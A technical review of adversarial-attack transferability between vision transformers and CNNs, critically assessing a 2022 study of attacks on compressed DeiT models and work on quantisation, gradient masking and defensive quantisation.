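In Mahmood and colleagues' ImageNet results, attacks made on ViT-B fool ResNet-50 44.0% of the time, but attacks made on ResNet-50 fool ViT-B only 23.8% of the time. The gap is wider with BiT-50, which ViT-B attacks fool 40.8% of the time and whose own attacks fool ViT-B 9.8% of the time. Shao and colleagues saw the same pattern with FGSM, where attacks made on ViTs transferred well to CNNs but attacks made on CNNs transferred poorly to ViTs.

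The asymmetry also appears in attacks that don't use the source model's gradients, so gradients alone don't explain it. In *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges used Square Attack and RayS, which only query the source model, and found that examples made on ViTs again fooled CNNs more often than examples made on CNNs fooled ViTs. They suggest that these perturbations mainly disturb local features, to which ViTs are less sensitive.

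However, the pattern does not hold for every pair. On CIFAR-100, Mahmood and colleagues' attacks on ResNet-164 fooled a ViT-B that uses 16 × 16 patches 24.5% of the time, while attacks on that ViT fooled ResNet-164 only 7.5% of the time. Attacks on the same ViT fooled the BiT models 44.5% and 47.9% of the time, much more often than attacks on the BiT models fooled the ViT. Which direction transfers better therefore depends on the CNN and the dataset.

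Shao and colleagues explain the asymmetry by frequency, meaning how quickly a pattern changes from pixel to pixel. Smooth shading has low frequency, while sharp edges and fine texture have high frequency. They hypothesize that CNNs learn many high-frequency patterns that correlate with the training labels but carry little meaning, and that ViTs learn fewer of them.

To test this, they computed a 40-step PGD perturbation on each model and split it into frequencies with a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. They kept only the low or the high frequencies, converted the result back into pixels and added it to the image. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy at an attack budget of 0.01.

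| Model | No attack | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 55.8 | 33.4 | 0.9 |
| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet front end | 84.0 | 79.0 | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 80.1 | 75.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 59.0 | 3.3 | 0.4 |

The low-frequency part lowers the scores of ViT-B and the ResNet by about the same amount, 20 and 19 points, but the high-frequency part lowers the ResNet's score by 74 points and ViT-B's by only 42. The two hybrids behave more like the ResNet. One takes its patches from a CNN's output, and the other, T2T-ViT, repeatedly merges neighbouring tokens before the main transformer blocks, which helps it learn edges and lines.

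Comparisons down a column are more informative than comparisons across a row, because the two filters keep very different shares of the coefficients. The high-frequency filter keeps 192 × 192 of the 224 × 224 coefficients, or about 73%, while the low-frequency filter keeps 32 × 32, or about 2%. The low-frequency filter would therefore remove nearly all of a perturbation spread evenly over all frequencies. Shao and colleagues also filtered the perturbation after computing it, and an attack optimised within the low frequencies from the start could do more damage.

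They extend the result to transfer by assuming that high-frequency perturbations exploit patterns peculiar to one model and so should transfer poorly. An attacker working on a ViT gains less from such patterns and has to rely more on changes that also affect other models.

Aldahdooh and colleagues seem to contradict this. In the examples they display, perturbations made on ResNets are concentrated at low frequencies, while those made on ViTs spread across the whole range. But these plots don't show which part of a perturbation fools the model. In another experiment, they attacked each model with PGD at 4/255 and then saved the images as JPEGs, which discards fine detail. ResNet-50's error rate fell from 98.7% to 27.9%, but ViT-B's fell only from 99.5% to 90.2%. The attack on ViT-B evidently did not depend on the detail that JPEG removed, which fits Shao and colleagues' account.

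The frequency account doesn't fit the results perfectly, because VGG16, an older CNN, still misclassified 73.8% of its images after JPEG compression. Both studies also tested each filtered or compressed image on the model it was made on. The account is a plausible explanation of the asymmetry, but these experiments support it only indirectly.

### Larger transformers and the self-ensemble attack

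Aldahdooh and colleagues found that FGSM examples made on larger ViTs transferred less well within a model family than those made on smaller ones. In *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) asked whether the features of large ViTs are less useful to an attacker or whether the usual attacks fail to exploit them.

A standard attack on a ViT computes its loss from the last block's class token, so earlier blocks affect the perturbation only through that token. Naseer and colleagues found that MI-FGSM, computed this way, did not fool classifiers built on the early blocks. The perturbation changed the model's final output but had little effect on its intermediate features, which other models are perhaps more likely to share.

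Their solution, the self-ensemble, uses the fact that every block outputs a class token of the same length. The model's final classifier can therefore read any of them. If $f_i$ is the $i$-th block and $g$ the final classifier, stopping after block $k$ gives a smaller classifier

$$\mathcal{F}_k = g \circ f_k \circ \cdots \circ f_1,$$

and a ViT with $n$ blocks contains $n$ of them. The attacker looks for one perturbation that fools as many as possible by maximising their joint loss:

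$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{F}_k(x'), y).$$

Because the first block contributes to all $n$ terms of the sum and the last block to only one, the perturbation has to disturb the early and middle blocks, and quirks of the last few blocks matter less.

This has a weakness on its own because training fits the final classifier only to the last class token, so it performs poorly on earlier ones. In the DeiT models, classifiers that stopped within the first six blocks had almost zero accuracy, and an attacker gains little from fooling a classifier that is already wrong.

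To correct this, Naseer and colleagues added a step called token refinement, which attaches a small module to the output of each transformer block. The module arranges the 196 patch tokens in their original 14 × 14 grid, passes them through a convolutional block and averages the result into one vector. A linear layer adjusts the class token separately, and the final classifier takes the sum of the two vectors as input. They froze the original model and trained only these modules for one pass through ImageNet, which took less than a day on a single graphics card even for DeiT-B.

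The tests used 5,000 ImageNet images that both ResNet-50 and ViT-S classified correctly, a perturbation budget of 16/255, and ten steps for the iterative attacks. The measure is the percentage of images for which the target model's predicted label changed. The table shows results for MI-FGSM. T2T-7 is a small T2T-ViT.

| Source | Attack | ResNet-152 | ViT-L | ViT-S | T2T-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
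| DeiT-T (5 million weights) | Plain | 45.6 | 63.8 | 96.4 | 77.7 |
| DeiT-T | Self-ensemble with refinement | 54.0 | 79.1 | 99.1 | 85.5 |
| DeiT-S (22 million) | Plain | 45.1 | 63.4 | 94.2 | 68.0 |
| DeiT-S | Self-ensemble with refinement | 61.7 | 84.3 | 99.4 | 89.1 |
| DeiT-B (86 million) | Plain | 44.7 | 57.5 | 84.7 | 59.3 |
| DeiT-B | Self-ensemble | 54.3 | 70.4 | 94.5 | 73.7 |
| DeiT-B | Self-ensemble with refinement | 70.2 | 81.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 |

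With the plain attack, DeiT-B is a worse source than DeiT-T for every target in the table, though the difference is tiny for ResNet-152. Larger sources don't always transfer worse, since transfer to T2T-24, a deeper T2T-ViT, rose with source size from 48.4% to 54.4%. With refinement, DeiT-B becomes the best of the three sources for ResNet-152 and, narrowly, for T2T-7, while DeiT-S is the best for ViT-L. Much of the apparent weakness of large ViTs as sources therefore came from the plain attack.

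Naseer and colleagues attribute the gain from refinement to intermediate classifiers making better use of their tokens. The convolutional block inside each module may also contribute, because it makes the source partly a CNN. With DeiT-B as the source, refinement added about 16 points to the self-ensemble's success rate against each of the four CNN targets. Against the five transformers, its effect ranged from a slight loss to a gain of 16 points. This pattern is consistent with the convolution helping but doesn't prove it, because some of the transformer rates were already close to 100%.

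Refinement also helps less when the attack includes random resizing. With diverse inputs, which adds this resizing to MI-FGSM, attacks from DeiT-B changed ViT-L's label on 61.4% of images. The self-ensemble raised this to 79.1%, and adding refinement gave 78.9%. An attacker with limited time could skip refinement's extra training when targeting a model like ViT-L, although refinement still added more than six percentage points against ResNet-152.

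The same perturbations also disrupted models that do other tasks, so an attacker does not always need a source model that does the same task as the target. DETR, a transformer that locates objects in an image, scored 38.5 on the usual detection measure (mean average precision) without an attack. MI-FGSM examples computed on DeiT-B, which only classifies images, reduced the score to 22.9. The self-ensemble with refinement reduced it to 16.9, and adding diverse inputs reduced it to 11.1.

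### Why using part of the source can raise transfer

Each classifier in the self-ensemble leaves out the later blocks of the ViT, which helps the attack transfer to other models. The full gradient is the best guide for a white-box attack on the source, but it also reflects details that only the source has, and an iterative attack overfits to them.

Attacks on CNNs use the same idea. In a ResNet, a skip connection carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the output, so the gradient has two routes backwards. The skip gradient method (SGM) gives more weight to the route that bypasses the layers. Yu and colleagues compared SGM with PGD on a ResNet-50 source. Both attacks fooled the source almost every time, but SGM raised the success rate from 2.3% to 13.4% against ViT-B and from 2.9% to 14.6% against Swin-B. LinBP, which skips the nonlinear layers when computing the gradient,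 reached 9.5% against ViT-B and 11.3% against Swin-B. In each case, a less faithful gradient produced perturbations that worked better on other models.

Variance tuning changes where the attacker computes the gradient and leaves the model alone. Wang and colleagues define the gradient variance at an image $x$ as

$$V_\epsilon(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\nabla_{x'}\mathcal{L}(f(x'),y)\right] - \nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f(x),y),$$

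where $x'$ ranges over images near $x$. The attack, VMI-FGSM, adds this to the gradient at $x$ before updating the momentum. In this form, the gradient at $x$ cancels out and leaves the average gradient of the neighbourhood. Features that appear at only one point tend to average away. What remains is more likely to resemble another model's gradient, which helps the attack transfer.

Discarding information from the source model does not always improve transfer. The translation-invariant attack (TI) blurs the gradient, on the reasoning that a CNN gives much the same answer when an image shifts slightly. Yu and colleagues found that TI lowered transfer from ViT-B to all the other transformers they tested. Transfer to ViT-S was 39.8% with TI, compared with 57.6% with PGD. The attacker has to discard what is specific to the source and keep what the target shares, so the right choice depends on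 both models.

### Robust targets or weak attacks

Attacks computed on CNNs usually failed to fool Mahmood and colleagues' ImageNet ViTs, even though adversarial examples for these ViTs were plentiful. The ViTs classified 80% to 85% of clean images correctly, but their robust accuracy was 0.0% under white-box PGD with the same budget as in the transfer tests. For ordinary ViTs at the usual budgets, a low transfer rate therefore means that the attack failed to find the adversarial examples that work, not that the ViT resists them.

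It could still be that the examples that fool ViTs and those that fool CNNs rarely coincide. Mahmood and colleagues tested this with the Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA), which attacks a ViT and a CNN together. At each step it follows the sign of a blended gradient,

$$G = \sum_{k} \alpha_k \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_k + \sum_{v} \alpha_v\, \phi_v \odot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_v,$$

where $k$ runs over the CNNs, $v$ over the ViTs, and the weights $\alpha$ set how much each model counts. The factor $\phi_v$ is specific to transformers. To obtain it, the attacker averages the attention weights of all heads in each block, allows for the skip connections, multiplies the results from block to block and then multiplies by the image. The outcome is a map of how strongly each part of the image feeds into the ViT's answer. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel, so the ViT's gradient counts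 most where the model attends most.

SAGA's target was an ensemble that chose one of two models at random for each image. On ImageNet, the two were a ViT-L with 512 × 512 inputs and a large BiT model. Attacks made on only one model transferred from the ViT to the BiT model 26.3% of the time and from the BiT model to the ViT 13.5% of the time. SAGA succeeded against the ensemble 91.8% of the time. If each model is equally likely to be chosen, at least about 84% of SAGA's images must have fooled both. Attacks on only one model usually failed to find these shared adversarial examples.

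SAGA needs the gradients of both models, so it does not help an attacker who has access to neither. In 2021, low transfer between model families was an obstacle for such an attacker. Mahmood and colleagues simulated an attacker who had all of CIFAR-10's training data, labelled it by querying the ensemble, and trained a ViT on those labels to generate adversarial examples. The ensemble still classified 57% of these examples correctly, 26.2 percentage points more than a single model did.

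Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark shows how much transfer depends on the attack. The table below compares MI-FGSM with other attacks, all computed on ResNet-50 with the same images and budget. PiT and Visformer are two other transformer designs, and the average covers all 13 models and defences in the benchmark.

| Attack | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 14.5 | 22.5 | 26.2 | 28.1 | 38.3 |
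| AI-FGTM | 13.2 | 20.5 | 26.1 | 25.8 | 36.3 |
| PI-FGSM | 16.3 | 16.9 | 25.3 | 20.6 | 44.7 |
| VMI-FGSM | 31.9 | 47.0 | 54.5 | 53.5 | 52.7 |
| GRA | 46.3 | 61.9 | 72.9 | 70.9 | 67.9 |

MI-FGSM almost always fools ResNet-50, the source model, so failure on the source does not explain its low rates on the transformers. GRA, another gradient-based attack, fools ViT more than three times as often as MI-FGSM, though it fools ResNet-50 slightly less often, at 97.5%. A study that used only MI-FGSM could report that ViT resists about 85% of attacks made on a CNN, even though GRA fools it nearly half the time.

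Newer attacks are not always stronger. AI-FGTM, which replaces the sign function with a smoother one and adapts the step size, does slightly worse than the older MI-FGSM on all four transformers. I-FGS²M and VA-I-FGSM also have lower averages than MI-FGSM, at 31.4% and 32.3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that some earlier studies may not have compared their methods fairly. I-FGS²M and VA-I-FGSM do beat I-FGSM, the momentum-free method they modify, which averages 27.7%, so their changes may still have some value when combined with momentum.

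An attack can also do better on average but worse on transformers. PI-FGSM beats MI-FGSM by more than six points overall, mostly through gains on CNNs and defended models, but does worse on PiT, Visformer and Swin. Yu and colleagues found in 2023 that the ranking of attacks changes with the source and target models and can even reverse. In their tests, no single adversarial example fooled all 18 target models, which included CNNs, transformers and two less common types of network.

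ViT is harder to fool than the other three transformers under every attack in the table, even as the rates rise. But this ranking is specific to attacks made on ResNet-50. In Yu and colleagues' tests with ViT-B as the source, other ViTs were much easier to fool than ResNet-50. A low rate therefore depends on the combination of source, target and attack, and does not measure the target's robustness in general.

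The studies disagree even for similar combinations of attack and models. MI-FGSM attacks made on ResNet-50 fooled a ViT 14.5% of the time in Wang and colleagues' benchmark and ViT-B 6.2% of the time in Yu and colleagues' tests. Mahmood and colleagues reported 23.8% for ViT-B with the best of three attacks. All three studies used a budget of about 16/255. VMI-FGSM was far better than MI-FGSM in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, but in Yu and colleagues' tests it was worse against every transformer, whether the attacks were made on ResNet-50 or ViT-B. The studies used different images and ways of counting, and may also have used different model weights and attack settings.

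These gaps are large enough to hide a moderate effect of compression, so a researcher who attacks a compressed ViT has to run the same attack on the full model rather than take its rate from another paper. The attack's success rate also needs room to rise or fall. At 16/255, plain MI-FGSM examples from DeiT-T change ViT-S's label on 96.4% of images, and an experiment with rates that high could hardly detect an increase caused by compression.

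## A 2022 test of compressed vision transformers

Most of the experiments behind the three views used CNNs. In *Attacking Compressed Vision Transformers* (2022, published in the proceedings of a 2023 conference), Parekh, Shukla and Shah set out to repeat Zhao and colleagues' work using ViTs instead. They tested four modified kinds of DeiT, transferring attacks from the full model to the modified one and vice versa. They concluded that quantised and pruned models are easier to attack than the originals, and that models compressed by weight multiplexing are harder. The evidence for this ranking is weak, because they did not test all the models with the same attacks and some of those attacks give misleading transfer rates.

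### Models and attacks

All the models classify ImageNet photographs. Parekh and colleagues changed DeiT in these ways:

- Dynamic quantisation, a feature of the software library PyTorch, converts the weights of a finished model to 8-bit integers and chooses the scale of the activations while the model runs.
- Token pruning relies on a small added module to score the tokens. Parekh and colleagues trained three such models, with keep rates of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5.
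- Plain distillation trains a network of about the original's size to match a teacher.
- Weight multiplexing makes several transformer blocks share one set of weights, and also uses distillation.

The table gives their model sizes in megabytes.

| DeiT version | Original | Distilled | Weight-multiplexed | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 22 | 23 | 12 | 6.4 |
| Small | 85 | 86 | 44 | 23 |
| Base | 331 | 334 | 169 | 89 |

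The distilled models are slightly larger than the originals, so they are not compressed. Token pruning at a keep rate of 0.5 cut the arithmetic for one image from 4.6 to 1.9 billion operations and raised throughput from 1,338 to 2,527 images a second. Because this study pruned tokens and Zhao and colleagues pruned weights, its pruning results do not confirm or contradict theirs.

For white-box attacks, Parekh and colleagues used universal perturbations. PyTorch does not pass gradients through its quantised models, so they tested those models only with three attacks that need no gradients. The spatial attack rotates and shifts the image, the salt-and-pepper attack turns scattered pixels black or white, and the third blends the image with random noise. The missing gradients are a software limit that an attacker can get around by approximating the rounding step.

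They also do not rule out the most useful transfer test. An attacker can use the full DeiT's gradients to compute a perturbation, then try the perturbed image on the 8-bit copy, which only needs to return predictions. Parekh and colleagues do not describe such a test.

### How weight multiplexing works

The method comes from Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *MiniViT*. It builds on ordinary weight sharing, in which the same weights $\theta$ serve several blocks in turn. If $Z_i$ stands for the tokens that enter block $i$, each block computes

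$$Z_{i+1} = f(Z_i;\, \theta).$$

The model file holds $\theta$ only once, but the model still runs every block, so sharing saves memory and no computation. Sharing alone halved DeiT-S from 22 to 11 million weights and lowered its accuracy from 79.9% to 78.3%. It also made training unstable, and the features in the last few layers drifted away from the original model's. Zhang and colleagues blame the strict identity of the weights, and their remedy gives each block a small set of private weights $\theta'_i$:

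$$Z_{i+1} = f(Z_i;\, \theta, \theta'_i).$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. Group adjacent blocks, for example in pairs, and give each group one set of attention weights and one two-layer network. Every block keeps its own normalisation layers, which rescale the tokens.

2. Add two small matrices, $F^{(1)}$ and $F^{(2)}$, to the attention layer of each block. With $M$ heads, the attention map $A_n$ and the output $h_k$ become

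$$A_n = \text{softmax}\!\left(\sum_{m=1}^{M} F^{(2)}_{nm}\frac{Q_m K_m^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad h_k = \sum_{n=1}^{M} F^{(1)}_{kn} A_n V_k.$$

$F^{(2)}$ mixes the heads' scores before the softmax, and $F^{(1)}$ mixes the attention maps after it. Two blocks that share weights can then attend to different parts of the image. With DeiT-B's 12 heads, the two matrices have 288 entries in total, while one full block has about 7 million weights.

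3. Add a small convolution to the two-layer network. Zhang and colleagues left this step out for DeiT because it helped little.

4. Train the result to match a teacher, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{train} = \mathcal{L}_{pred} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{attn} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{hddn}.$$

The terms compare the two models' class probabilities, the relations among their queries, keys and values, and the relations among their tokens' hidden states. By default, $\beta$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.1.

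The last two terms work only if the teacher is also a transformer. Zhang and colleagues used a CNN as the teacher for DeiT, so they used only the first term. With both the private matrices and distillation, the half-size DeiT-S reached 80.7% accuracy, slightly above the original.

The degree of compression depends on how many blocks share their weights. When each pair of blocks shared weights, DeiT-B fell from 86 to 44 million weights and its accuracy rose from 81.8% to 83.2%. When all 12 blocks shared one set, it had 9 million weights and 79.8% accuracy.

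Parekh and colleagues write that multiplexing compressed their base model 9.7 times, from 86 million weights to 9 million. But their size table shows it shrinking only about twofold, from 331 to 169 megabytes. At 32 bits each, 44 million weights take up about 170 megabytes, and 9 million take up about 35. They therefore almost certainly tested the version in which pairs of blocks share weights, and the 9.7 figure comes from Zhang and colleagues' most extreme setting. The robustness results apply to twofold compression and may not hold at 9.7 times.

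### Reported findings

Parekh and colleagues give their attack success rates only as images of charts and tables. In the text, they report which model or direction did better but give no numbers, so the size of each difference is unknown here.

| Model | Attacks | Compared with the full model | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | Noise and spatial | More vulnerable | Better from the quantised to the full model than the reverse |
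| Token-pruned | Universal perturbations | More vulnerable | High from the full model, but lower as the model drops more tokens |
| Distilled | Not named in the text | Less robust than the multiplexed model | Very good from the full model |
| Weight-multiplexed | Not named in the text | More robust at all three sizes | Very good from the full model; attacks on the full model work better than those from distilled models |

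They also found that the spatial attack failed on ViTs in general, and that base models were more robust than small and tiny ones.

The paper concludes that high pruning sparsity "reduces the effectiveness of adversarial attacks", but its results section reports that models pruned by dropping tokens were more sensitive to attacks than the original. The two statements are compatible if the first is about attacks transferred from the full model. An attacker who has the pruned model can compute the attack on it directly and avoid the loss in transfer.

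Parekh and colleagues define the attack success rate as the number of attacks that made the model misclassify. They do not say whether they excluded images that the model already got wrong. If they included them, an attack with no effect would score about 28% against DeiT-Ti and 18% against DeiT-B, based on the clean accuracies that Zhang and colleagues list. That difference alone would make DeiT-B look more robust. The quantised models were slightly less accurate than the original DeiT-S, which would bias the comparison between them in the same way, though probably by much less.

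### Noise attacks that stop at the source's decision boundary

Parekh and colleagues cite Foolbox, a software library of adversarial attacks, for their three black-box attacks. According to its documentation, both noise attacks add noise until the model misclassifies the image. The amount of noise in the finished image therefore depends on how much is needed to make the source model misclassify it, which distorts any comparison between source models.

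Suppose the full model first misreads an image at noise level $s$, and its quantised copy does so at level $q$. Assume that both attacks use the same noise pattern and that adding more of it never restores the right answer. An attack made on the quantised model stops at $q$ and fools the full model if $q \ge s$. An attack made on the full model stops at $s$ and fools the quantised model if $s \ge q$. Apart from ties, exactly one of the two attacks transfers, so over a set of images the transfer rates $T$ satisfy

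$$T_{\text{quantised}\to\text{full}} + T_{\text{full}\to\text{quantised}} = 1.$$

If the quantised model tolerates more noise on 70% of the images, the rates are 70% and 30%, whether the difference in tolerance is small or large. Each attack may draw its own random noise, so the rates may not add up to exactly 100%, but the more tolerant source still has the advantage.

Under these assumptions, the finding that attacks transfer better from the quantised model shows only that this model usually withstands more noise. Parekh and colleagues similarly suggest that 8-bit quantisation makes the model more robust, so attacks made on it have to be stronger. But this conflicts with their finding that quantised models are more vulnerable. A model that fails at lower noise levels would produce fainter adversarial examples, which should transfer worse.

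Both results could be correct if they come from different attacks, or if the success rate counts images the model misclassifies even without an attack. A quantised model might also fail very easily on a few images while tolerating slightly more noise on most of the others. In none of these cases would the explanation hold for 8-bit models in general.

Attacks that use gradients can have the same problem. Demontis and colleagues distinguish minimum-distance attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error, from maximum-confidence attacks, which use the whole budget to make the model as wrong as possible. Maximum-confidence attacks tend to transfer better because their examples lie further beyond the source model's boundary, so small differences between the models matter less. Similarly, *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) found that compressing images before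 classification defended better against DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which look for minimal changes, than against attacks that work within a fixed budget.

A fair test would add the same amount of noise for every source model and repeat this at several noise levels. Experimenters could also report the noise level at which each model fails, which measures robustness to noise directly, without a transfer test.

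Even then, random noise would be a poor substitute for an adversarial attack. Random directions are almost at right angles to the gradient, so to first order, random noise would have to be several hundred times as large as a perturbation along the gradient to raise the loss equally. The linear approximation probably becomes inaccurate well before the noise is that large, but the difference is big enough that a model can tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail under a faint adversarial perturbation.

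Stronger attacks that need no gradients were available in Foolbox, including HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack, which use only the labels that a model returns. By default, the Boundary Attack starts from the result of the blended-noise attack and then takes up to 25,000 steps to find a smaller perturbation. The study tested its quantised models with the blended-noise attack but not with the search that makes the Boundary Attack powerful.

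### Whether weight sharing made the models robust

The result for multiplexed models is the study's main evidence that compression protects against attacks. However, Zhang and colleagues' compressed DeiT models differ from the originals in more than weight sharing. They average the tokens instead of using a class token, encode the relative positions of patches, and learn from a CNN teacher. Zhang and colleagues also trained them from scratch instead of starting from DeiT's weights. If Parekh and colleagues used the same design, any of these changes could have made the models harder to attack. The right control would be a model with all these changes but without shared weights.

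Zhang and colleagues found that the half-size models were more accurate than the originals, while Parekh and colleagues report that theirs were marginally less accurate. If accuracy did drop, errors on clean images cannot explain the apparent robustness, and the explanation must be the design or the training.

Parekh and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer well from the original DeiT to both distilled models because the distilled models depend on the original's output probabilities. This requires the original to have been their teacher, which is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues' multiplexed DeiT learned from a CNN, as did Touvron and colleagues' distilled DeiT by default. The plain distilled base model in the size table is larger than the original by 3 megabytes, about the size of the second classifier that Touvron and colleagues added for distillation. But Parekh and colleagues call their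 distilled models "born again networks", a term for students with the same design as their teacher. If the teacher was a CNN, the models' similar architecture and training data more likely explain the good transfer.

They also found that attacks made on multiplexed models fooled the original more often than attacks made on distilled ones, which they again attribute to the source's robustness. This has some independent support in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), which examines the finding that models adversarially trained with a small budget make better sources than ordinary models. But those models became robust through adversarial training, and robustness from weight sharing may not have the same effect. The multiplexed source may also have produced larger perturbations, if the search for a universal perturbation stopped once it had fooled enough images. Comparing perturbations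 of equal size would show which explanation is right.

### A later summary that does not match the paper

Parekh later described the study on a personal website, in a post titled *Pruned but Not Protected*. The post lists magnitude pruning and quantisation to 8 or 4 bits, but the paper reports only token pruning and 8-bit quantisation. According to the post, compression "preserves or increases adversarial vulnerability", which leaves out the paper's finding that multiplexed models were more robust. The post also compares transfer to compressed versions with transfer between different architectures, whereas the paper describes attacks only between full models and their compressed versions.

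The post goes on to explain the results by attention heads. It claims that the heads most important for robustness are also the most "parameter-intensive", that magnitude pruning removes them first, and that quantisation damages them most. The paper contains no measurement of individual heads, and the explanation has several problems:

- All heads in a DeiT block have the same number of weights. If "parameter-intensive" instead means that a head's weights are large, magnitude pruning would remove them last.

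- Token pruning, the method that the paper tested, keeps every head.

- The post claims that a compressed model loses its defences while its decision boundaries keep their geometry. But how far an image lies from the boundary determines how large a change is needed to fool the model. If the boundaries had not moved, the model would be exactly as robust as before.

An experimenter could test a version of this idea by removing one head at a time from a full DeiT and measuring robust accuracy, then checking which heads compression alters most. Until someone does so, the head explanation is a hypothesis. The post's advice that engineers test the compressed model itself, and include attacks made on the full model, does not depend on that hypothesis.

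## Whether quantisation blocks attacks or only hides gradients

An attack on a quantised network can fail because rounding removes the perturbation before it affects the output, which would be real protection. It can also fail because quantisation hides the gradients the attack relies on, which is called gradient masking. The adversarial examples then still exist, and an attack computed on another model can find them. Parekh and colleagues attacked their 8-bit DeiT models without gradients and could not tell these two cases apart. Other experiments, nearly all on CNNs, suggest that 8-bit quantisation mostly hides gradients. At lower precision, the outcome seems to depend heavily on whether engineers retrain the network.

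### The quantiser

A uniform quantiser replaces a number $a$ with

$$Q(a) = s \cdot \text{clip}\left(\text{round}\left(\frac{a}{s}\right),\, q_{\min},\, q_{\max}\right).$$

Quantisation divides a value by a step size $s$, rounds to the nearest whole number, clips the result to the available range and multiplies by $s$ again. For signed 8-bit integers, the range is −128 to 127. Rounding moves a value by at most half a step, but clipping can move a very large value much further.

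Engineers choose the step sizes in two main ways. Post-training quantisation sets only the steps and ranges, usually using a small set of calibration images, and does not retrain the weights. Quantisation-aware training rounds the numbers during training, so the weights adapt to the rounding. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Quantization Aware Attack* that the post-training method needs much less computation but loses more accuracy. The choice also affects transfer, because post-training quantisation produces a rounded copy of the original network, while quantisation-aware training can move the weights far from their starting values.

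### Rounding can erase a disturbance or enlarge it

Suppose the quantisation step is 0.1 and an attacker's perturbation raises an activation by 0.03. An activation of 0.26 rises to 0.29, and both values round to 0.3, so rounding removes the change. An activation of 0.24 rises to 0.27, and its rounded value goes from 0.2 to 0.3, so rounding increases the change from 0.03 to 0.1.

If a layer's activations are spread evenly between the rounding points, 30% of them jump by 0.1 and 70% do not change. The average change is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, the same as without rounding, but the root mean square change grows from 0.03 to about 0.055 because it gives large changes more weight. Rounding therefore turns a small, even shift into larger, scattered ones. The next layer adds up many activations, so a shift in a consistent direction largely survives.

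*Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) measured the effect in a Wide ResNet, a CNN with many channels in each layer. It recorded the distance between the first layer's activations for 128 CIFAR-10 images and those for adversarial versions of the same images. Rounding the activations to 3 bits reduced this distance for perturbations of up to about 3 on the 0 to 255 scale, but increased it for larger ones. The reduction probably reflects an uneven spread of activations. The network's activation function, ReLU6, sets negative values to zero and caps positive values at 6. With 3 bits, the rounding step is about 0.86, so any value below 0.43 rounds to zero and small disturbances near zero disappear.

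Lin and colleagues found that a perturbation that was faint in the image grew in relative size from layer to layer, so by the deeper layers it was large enough for rounding to enlarge it further. They call this error amplification, and found that it was worse with fewer bits.

*TREND* (2020) supports the idea that it matters where the rounding happens. It trained versions of a CNN that round the input image itself, and attacks transferred very poorly to those that kept only 1 or 2 bits per colour value. With 2 bits, the levels are 85 apart on the 0 to 255 scale, so a perturbation of 8 moves fewer than one in ten evenly spread colour values to another level. The rounding also happens before any layer can amplify the perturbation.

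Lin and colleagues' remedy limits the amplification. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the most by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs, and for a chain of $L$ layers

$$\text{Lip}(f) \le \prod_{i=1}^{L} \text{Lip}(\phi_i).$$

If each of 28 layers could enlarge a change by just 10%, the whole chain could enlarge it about 14 times. Defensive Quantization adds a penalty to the training loss,

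$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_l \left\|W_l^\top W_l - I\right\|^2,$$

which pushes each weight matrix $W_l$ towards one that preserves lengths. The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly it does so. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with FGSM at a budget of 8/255 and $\beta$ = 0.001 for the defended networks.

| Training | Test | Full precision | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
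|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | No attack | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 92.8 | 84.9 | 42.0 |
| Conventional | FGSM | 39.3 | 30.2 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| Defensive | No attack | 95.9 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 95.8 |
| Defensive | FGSM | 49.1 | 51.8 | 49.8 | 51.3 | 50.4 | 51.3 |

At 4 bits, the conventionally quantised network lost less than a percentage point of clean accuracy but about half its robust accuracy, so errors on clean images can't explain the drop in robustness. Attacks transferred from a separately trained VGG-16 also did more damage to the conventionally quantised networks than to the full-precision one. These results are good evidence that quantisation adds fragility, at least at 5 bits and below.

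Lin and colleagues' result can be reconciled with Zhao and colleagues' finding that attacks weakened slightly at 4 bits, if coarser steps make a network more fragile and a lower ceiling offsets some of that. Zhao and colleagues attribute the protection to the lower ceiling of their 4-bit numbers, which also had larger steps. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, ReLU6 keeps the ceiling at 6 for every bit width, so only the steps change.

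Most of the benefit of Defensive Quantization comes from the penalty, which raises the full-precision network's accuracy under FGSM from 39.3% to 49.1%. Quantisation adds at most 2.7 percentage points. Stronger attacks still succeed. A 1-bit network with a higher $\beta$ had 4% accuracy under white-box PGD at 8/255, compared with 1% for an ordinary network. Lin and colleagues write that their method consistently improves robustness to transferred attacks, but in one of their CIFAR-10 comparisons, without adversarial training, accuracy on PGD examples transferred from VGG-16 fell from 64% to 50% with the defence.

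### Zero slopes and the straight-through estimator

A graph of the quantiser is a staircase. Its slope is zero on each flat step, where a tiny change in the input leaves the output unchanged, and undefined at each jump. Software finds the gradient of the loss with respect to the image by multiplying the slopes of all the layers together, so a single zero makes the whole product zero.

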